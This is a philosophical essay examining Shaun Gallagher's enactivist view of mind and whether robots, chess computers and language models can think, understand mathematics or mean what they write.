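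The best-known evidence for theory theory comes from false-belief tests. A child watches a puppet called Maxi put a toy in a box and leave. Another puppet moves the toy to a basket. When Maxi returns, the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for the toy. Most three-year-olds say the basket, where the toy is, and most four-year-olds say the box. Many psychologists conclude that children start to understand false beliefs at about four.

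Gallagher replies that the test puts the child in the unusual position of a spectator. A three-year-old who gets Maxi wrong can still tell that the experimenter has asked a question and wants an answer. Three-year-olds also do much better in versions of the test that let them interact with Maxi, and eighteen-month-olds pass one in which they help a real person find a toy. Gallagher thinks four-year-olds do better in the standard test because they have become better at following and telling stories, and he cites studies in which training in storytelling improved children's scores.

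This is good evidence that the standard test underestimates young children, but weaker evidence against theory theory. A toddler who helps someone find a toy might do so by working out what that person believes, and stories might be how children learn the theory. In other experiments, the way thirteen-month-olds looked at people suggested that they were sensitive to those people's false beliefs, even though the infants were only watching. Gallagher's explanation is that the infants are responding to possibilities for interaction that they see but cannot act on. But to respond correctly, the infants must keep track of who saw the toy move, which is close to what theory theorists mean by attributing a belief.

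Grush objects that the driver's brain may infer the intention without the driver noticing. Simulation theorists can make this objection as well as theory theorists. Grush accepts that people deal with one another smoothly long before they can explain one another's behaviour, and that their explanations depend on this earlier skill. He doubts only that the skill is the deepest level of explanation.

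A self-driving car approaching the same pedestrian might use the person's posture and glances to estimate the chance that they will step out, and brake if the chance is above 20 per cent. A passenger would notice only that the car slowed at the right moment. But a calculation made the car brake, so a quick and fitting response is no evidence that nothing was calculated. Human drivers may work differently, but we can't find out by asking them how braking feels.

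Simulation theorists often cite mirror neurons, which fire both when someone performs an action and when they see somebody else perform it. Gallagher suggests in his 2023 book that this activity prepares the observer to respond rather than copying the other person's mental state. This fits the case of the driver, who soon brakes. But the driver's brain must still distinguish a pedestrian who is about to cross from one who is looking for a bus, and it may do so by inference.

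### Building a social robot

Gallagher is not opposed to building robots that interact with people, and he has contributed to a large robotics project, working on the nature of gesture and whether a robot could use gestures to communicate. In *Social cognition and social robots*, Gallagher (2007) argues that neither theory theory nor simulation theory is an adequate account of how people understand each other, even in combination. He thinks whether either theory is true of people matters more than the natural question of how a robot built on one would differ from a robot built on the other.

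By 2013 Gallagher had concluded that a workable social robot will have to follow enactive principles, whichever theory its designers favour.

A robot that infers or simulates what people want still has to turn to the right person, recognise a pause as its turn to speak, and respond in time. Gallagher's 2017 book includes an example from the linguistic anthropologist Charles Goodwin, in which one girl accuses another of cheating at hopscotch. The accuser steps into the other girl's path and gestures at where the beanbag landed as she speaks. A robot that processed only her words would miss much of the accusation, and one that made an accusation in words alone would be less effective.

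This is convincing as advice to engineers, but Grush could accept all of it, because a program that makes inferences could control the robot's gestures and timing. The 2013 conclusion is also about whether the robot *works*. A robot that takes turns perfectly in conversation might still understand nothing, and Searle would say that this is the case.

### What kind of body?

Suppose engineers gave a language model control of a humanoid robot, and it could open doors and clear tables when asked. The model would then have the sensors and limbs that supporters of the robot reply wanted.

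Searle would reply that a robot body only gives the program more symbols to process. Anyone who thinks that understanding consists largely in skilled action should be more impressed by a program that can control a body. For Gallagher, however, controlling a body is only a small part of having one.

Gallagher puts much more weight on feelings and bodily needs. His 2023 book cites experiments in which people wearing a heavy backpack judged a slope to be steeper than people without one did. In another, people recognised fearful faces more easily, and saw them as more fearful, while their hearts were contracting than while their hearts were relaxing. Findings like these show that the body affects how people perceive things, but not that a robot without a heart perceives nothing or would need one to understand the word "steep".

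Compassion is a harder case for a robot, because feeling seems to be part of what the word means. In *The pattern theory of compassion*, Gallagher, Raffone and Aglioti (2024) argue that people often confuse compassion with empathy and sympathy. They define it as a pattern of related factors, including physiological, cognitive and affective processes, relations with other people, and a motivation to act. In his lecture *Compassion*, subtitled "Real and Artificial", Gallagher uses this theory to ask whether an AI system could be compassionate, a question that both computer scientists and Buddhist scholars have raised. He says that compassion has a "pragmatic reality", and he borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if recognising it helps us to describe and predict things.

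A robot nurse might notice a patient shivering, speak gently and fetch a blanket. It has the helpful behaviour and perhaps something like the relationship, but it has no racing pulse and, as far as anyone knows, no concern. The robot lacks compassion if compassion requires the whole pattern, but if a pattern can survive the loss of some of its parts, the robot might pass Dennett's test, since people could predict what it will do by treating it as compassionate.

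Other enactivists go further and require life itself. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described an organism as a system that continually produces its own parts. It must keep regulating itself to stay alive, and Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues argue that this is why things have meaning for it. On this view, a robot loses nothing by running out of power, because somebody can recharge it. Putting living cells in the robot may not be enough either. Nasuto, Roesch and Spencer (2015), in *Zombie mouse in a Chinese room*, discuss robots controlled by living nerve tissue and argue that Searle's argument applies to them too. They look for understanding in the way brain and body work together. The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke is more hopeful and thinks a robot with several layers of bodily self-regulation might have a basis for emotion and meaning.

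Gallagher presents the argument from life as one of several strands of enactivism. He is clearer about humans than about machines. Human thinking, he says, depends on a body that is alive, has feelings and grows up among other people. His work on social robots requires bodily interaction with people but not life. He recommends enactive principles for these robots, so he must believe that something that isn't alive can follow at least some of them.

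Gallagher's discussion of a brain in a vat leaves the same question open. In this thought experiment, scientists keep a brain alive in a tank and feed it signals that give it the same experiences as a person with a body. Gallagher objects that they would also have to supply the hormones, emotions and precisely timed signals that a body provides. He quotes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who says they would end up building a substitute body. This is a good argument that a human brain needs something like a body. But if a substitute would do, the brain needs only what the body supplies, and engineers might one day supply that artificially. That is hard to reconcile with Gallagher's claim that the body's contribution is irreplaceable.

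## Can a system without a living body think?

Supporters of mind uploading hope to copy the information in a person's brain into a computer, so that the person can go on living there after the body dies. In *The Enactive Mind in the midst of Other People, Institutions, and Technology*, Gallagher says that this hope rests on a strongly cognitivist picture of the mind. On this picture, brains process information as computers do, silicon could carry out the same computations, and the information makes somebody the person they are, so moving the information would move the person.

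Gallagher objects that this assumes the body is unimportant, which enactivists dispute. If people's thinking and identity depend on their whole bodies and their interactions with the world, a copy of the information in the brain leaves out much of what made them who they were.

This is a good objection to copying only the brain. But a more careful uploader would also simulate the body and its surroundings. That raises the same question as the brain in a vat, whether a substitute could do what a living body does. In the interview, Gallagher gives no argument that it couldn't.

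Even if uploading is impossible, computers might still think. An upload has to preserve a particular human being, but a chess program or a language model doesn't have to work like a human brain.

### Three claims about computers

People easily confuse three claims about computers and thought. The explanatory claim is that computation over representations does not explain how people think. The performance claim is that computers cannot do what people do by thinking. The understanding claim is that a computer would not understand what it was doing even if it did these things as well as people. The performance claim can be false while the other two are true. For example, a pocket calculator does long division as well as anyone, but we learn little from this about how people divide, and few of us think the calculator understands division.

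Gallagher's texts support the explanatory claim most strongly. Gallagher, Hutto and colleagues (2013) write in *The brain as part of an enactive system* that the brain is "better conceived as participating in the action" than as representing or computing information. In the 2024 interview, Gallagher calls some computational models of the mind very sophisticated but asks whether they capture how cognition works or distort it. Someone could think these models distort cognition and still expect computers to perform as well as people.

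Dreyfus made the performance claim about several kinds of program. Gallagher comes closest to it in his view that a workable social robot must follow enactive principles, but this view concerns how to build such a robot and assumes that one can be built. He also gives only limited support to the understanding claim. He agrees with Searle that rules for manipulating symbols can never produce meaning by themselves, but this applies to a program considered apart from any body or surroundings, so it doesn't follow that no machine could understand anything.

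### A chess computer in enactivist terms

Grush challenges Gallagher's case for the explanatory claim with the example of the Novag Primo, a chess computer from the 1980s. The computer examines many possible sequences of future moves and chooses the move that leads to the best outcome. It is as clear a case as any of a machine that computes with representations. Grush then describes it in the terms enactivists use for people.

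He begins with interaction. Just as Gallagher looks beyond the brain to explain cognition, we have to look at the whole game to explain the Novag Primo's moves. Its processor and the opponent influence each other through a physical board, because each one's move depends on the other's last move.

The machine's perception is also action-oriented. It stores nothing about the size of its white bishop. For the machine, the bishop is simply something that can move in certain ways and capture certain pieces.

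*Making enactivism even more embodied* (Gallagher and Bower, 2014) also emphasises affect, which includes moods, desires and bodily feelings, and possibilities for interaction with other people. Grush replies that the Novag Primo, a chess computer, could not choose a move without assessing each position as good or bad, something to seek or avoid. On this view, part of what the bishop means to the computer is that losing it would be bad.

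To cover embodiment, Grush has to modify the machine slightly. The Novag Primo ran on batteries, and looking further ahead takes more time and energy. He imagines a version whose processor slows as the voltage drops, so that it searches fewer moves. Gallagher had cited the effects of hunger on the brain as evidence that cognition depends on the body, and a low battery would affect this machine's play in much the same way.

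Grush draws two possible lessons. One is that enactivist descriptions are no use in arguing against representations, because they also fit a machine that plainly uses representations. The other is that we miss something even about a chess computer if we treat it as a self-contained calculator, and must miss far more if we treat a person that way. He isn't sure which is right and suspects both may be.

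People who play chess by post are certainly thinking, even though they take turns, sometimes weeks apart. Their example answers an objection an enactivist might raise, that coupling is continuous while chess players take turns.

I think both lessons are right, because a computational description and an enactivist one can be true of the same machine. The calculations explain how the Novag Primo chose its move, and the game explains why it was analyzing that position. Gallagher can therefore keep a weaker version of the explanatory claim, that computation does not explain human thought *by itself*. To establish the stronger version, he needs to identify something people have that the chess computer lacks.

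### Having something at stake

The best enactivist answer is the argument from life: a living body has its own existence at stake, so things can be good or bad for it. The idea goes back to the philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993). Varela and Evan Thompson, whom Gallagher cites, made it part of enactivism. One of their examples is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which is food only because an organism needs it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, enactivists of all the main kinds look to living systems to understand minds and treat even the most abstract thinking as something an organism does.

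The Novag Primo has nothing like this at stake. Losing the bishop is bad only according to a scoring system its designers wrote, and a flat battery does it no harm, whereas hunger harms a living body.

Unlike a computer, a living creature has its existence at stake, which helps to explain why things matter to it. It is less clear that thinking requires anything to matter in this way. A bacterium has its existence at stake and cannot play chess, so having something at stake is not enough for playing chess. To show that it is necessary for thinking, an enactivist has to say what a chess computer fails to do without it. An enactivist could answer that the computer doesn't care whether it wins. Most people would agree, but many would add that it still worked out how to win.

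### Mathematics as a skill

Mathematics is a hard case for enactivists because it seems to depend little on the body. Gallagher treats it as a skill that grows out of simpler ones. In his 2023 book, he says solving a problem means moving things around, such as the terms of an equation or the parts of a geometrical figure. He regards concepts and thoughts as affordances too.

A pupil who has learned algebra and has to solve 2*x* + 6 = 14 sees the 6 as something to subtract from both sides, which leaves 2*x* = 8. She then sees 2*x* = 8 as something to halve, which gives *x* = 4. A pupil who hasn't learned algebra sees the same marks but none of these possibilities, much as a person who can't climb sees no route up a cliff.

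In *Doing the math*, Gallagher uses "affordance space" to mean the range of possibilities that a change in body or environment provides. He thinks this concept can help us work out what evolution and culture each contribute to mathematics. Written numerals, for example, are a cultural contribution. A schoolchild can easily multiply 48 by 27 in columns, but someone who has only the Roman numerals XLVIII and XXVII can't use that method.

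Gallagher also worked with Robb Lindgren on a project in which schoolchildren learned astronomy by acting out the path of an asteroid. The children kicked and ran to launch it across a simulation projected on the floor, then predicted where gravity would take it. In studies of 312 pupils, those who used their whole bodies understood the ideas better than those who controlled the same simulation with a mouse. Using the body can therefore help people learn abstract ideas. But the studies compared two ways of learning and did not test whether someone who has learned the ideas still needs a body to reason with them.

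Experiments with infants raise a different problem. *On Radical Enactivist Accounts of Arithmetical Cognition* (Pantsar, 2022) groups Gallagher with philosophers who hold that people represent numbers only once they have language and shared practices such as counting. In a 1992 experiment by Karen Wynn, infants watched one doll and then another go behind a screen. They looked longer when the screen lifted to show only one doll, as if surprised. Monkeys also have neurons that respond to particular numbers of objects. One enactivist reply is that brain activity can vary with a number without representing it.

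This reply works better for the monkeys than for the infants. A neuron that fires when two objects are in view may just be responding to them, but Wynn's dolls were hidden, so the infants' brains must have kept track of objects that were out of sight. This ability is decouplability, the mark of representation that Gallagher said was missing when someone catches a ball. Pantsar is right, however, that such results do not show that infants have the concept of a number or know any arithmetic. Gallagher could therefore accept that infants represent hidden dolls and still hold that mathematics proper begins with shared practices.

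### An AI disproves a conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a square grid, each one unit from its neighbours, give 12 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

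This refutes the performance claim for mathematics, because a system without a living body solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 80 years. The performance claim may still be true of other things, such as comforting a grieving friend, but its defenders can no longer say that original abstract thought in general requires a body.

The explanatory claim could still be true, because a computer need not find a proof the way a person would. But its defenders can no longer argue that human mathematicians must be doing something other than computation because computation could never produce such discoveries.

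Gallagher's account of mathematics does not predict that a computer would fail at it. If doing mathematics means seeing what one can do with symbols, and people learn this by practising with their culture's written mathematics, then a model trained on mathematical writing could acquire much of the same skill. Gallagher could answer that affordances are always relative to a body. This is convincing for climbing stairs, but it is hard to see which feature of the body lets someone subtract 6 from both sides of an equation.

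The disproof does not refute the claim about understanding either, because someone can accept the proof and still deny that the model understood it. Whether they are right depends on what understanding is.

### What counts as understanding?

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, compare two simple programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP has a table of past observations. EQUATION uses the formula

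*d* = 0.5 × *g* × *t*²,

where *d* is the distance, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. For a fall of two seconds on Earth, where *g* is about 9.8 metres per second squared, it gives 19.6 metres. In their example LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the test questions right and EQUATION only 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance.

On an ability-based account, understanding means performing well, so LOOK-UP may understand falling objects better. On a model-based account, understanding depends on what the system contains, and EQUATION has the advantage because it contains the relation between time and distance. Chen and colleagues don't choose between these accounts and allow for combinations of the two.

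However, an ability-based account need not favour LOOK-UP if the test is broad enough. The philosopher James Woodward connects understanding with the ability to say what would happen if things were different. If we ask about a two-second fall on the Moon, where *g* is about 1.6, EQUATION needs only a new value of *g* to give the answer, 3.2 metres. LOOK-UP cannot answer unless its table already includes results from drops there.

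The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture can't have looked up the answer, because nobody had found it. If understanding is broadly a matter of ability, the model therefore has some understanding of the problem. Gallagher's view of thinking as skilful know-how seems closest to this kind of account. To deny that the model understands any mathematics, he would have to add a further requirement.

Chen and colleagues discuss two further conditions that understanding might require. One is that the system acquired its model or ability through the right connections with what it understands. The other is conscious experience. Someone who knows that the Sun is 1.3 million times the size of the Earth may still learn something from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Perhaps a system without consciousness can't have this kind of understanding, but philosophers disagree about whether all understanding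 requires consciousness.

An enactivist could add a third requirement, a living body with something at stake. This is plausible for understanding hunger or fear, but the enactivist would need to argue that it also applies to understanding distances between points. Jonas's point about survival doesn't show that it does.

### Do language models mean what they write?

Language gives enactivists a stronger case than mathematics, because people use it mainly to deal with one another. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) argue that claims about the linguistic abilities of language models rest on the mistaken assumptions that a language is a complete thing that a model could capture and that data could contain all of it. They regard language as something people do together, with bodies and with something to lose. For example, someone who apologises to a friend is trying to save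 a friendship they could lose, while a model can write the same apology without having a friendship at stake.

Durt, Froese and Fuchs also deny that language models have experience or understanding of their own, but they think human experience and understanding help explain what the models can do. People's lives shape the patterns in what they write, and the models learn those patterns. This explains how a model can write sensibly about grief without having lost anyone. The explanation does not by itself show that the model understands nothing, since people also learn much of what they know from what others have written.

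*Sense-Making Reconsidered* poses a dilemma for these views. Enactivists had long held that a system without a living being's perspective could not have the linguistic competence that language models now have. Either the models can make sense of things without a living body, or this kind of competence doesn't require making sense of things. The second option requires enactivists to give up less, because they can still say that people speak as living bodies among other people. But they can no longer treat fluent language as evidence that the speaker has such a body or perspective.

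In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) take a position between those who credit language models with minds and those who dismiss them as text predictors. They argue that a model is not an autonomous agent, because it does not produce and maintain itself as an organism does, does not set its own goals, and largely depends on others to start and sustain its interactions. Yet they describe it as a "library-that-talks", which can take part in real conversations and carry out tasks whose purposes people supply.

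This is more persuasive than a flat denial because it identifies what the models lack without understating what they do. The point about interaction is the weakest of the three, since a model that works on a task for hours and chooses each step itself sustains much of its own activity. The point about self-maintenance is stronger, but it concerns agency, and something could understand a question without being an autonomous agent in this sense.

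### Thinking with AI

Noller (2025) argues in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* that we should see language models as a medium through which people act and think, rather than as objects. Chen and colleagues allow for a similar idea. We can ask whether a model understands a logic problem by itself, or whether the model and the person guiding it understand the problem as a unit.

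This fits Gallagher's view that institutions such as the law are part of human thinking. But we can still ask what each part contributes. If a mathematician asks a model for a proof and the model finds it alone, crediting the pair hides the fact that the model did nearly all the work.

On 27 April 2026, Gallagher gave a talk in Bologna called "From AI to ZI – Some Lessons from Myrmecology" (myrmecology is the study of ants). The University of Bologna's announcement, *From Artificial Intelligence to the Disorders of the Self*, does not explain "ZI", but it describes the talk as an enactivist reflection on AI that focuses on collective intelligence, embodied interaction and alternative models of sense-making.

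In the 2024 interview, Gallagher is more concerned with what technology does to its users. He says that institutions grow out of people's dealings with one another, then become autonomous and change those dealings, sometimes for the worse. He also discusses individual tools. A carpenter uses a familiar hammer without thinking about it, which Gallagher calls experiential transparency. Epistemic transparency means knowing how a technology works, or at least what it can do. He adds hermeneutical transparency, an understanding of what the technology is doing to us. He worries that a technology people use often may alter their minds in ways they didn't expect, or even "hijack" them, and he says there are examples of this in AI.

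Suppose someone uses a chatbot to write every difficult letter. Even if they understand well how it works, after a year they may find it hard to begin such a letter alone, or to decide what they want to say before the chatbot suggests something. Because the chatbot is so easy to use, they may not notice the change until they have to write without it.

Gallagher suggests that knowing how a technology works may help us find out what it does to us. This knowledge probably helps a little, but an engineer who understands the chatbot perfectly could lose the same skill without noticing. Finding out would require comparing what people can do without the chatbot before and after a year of using it.
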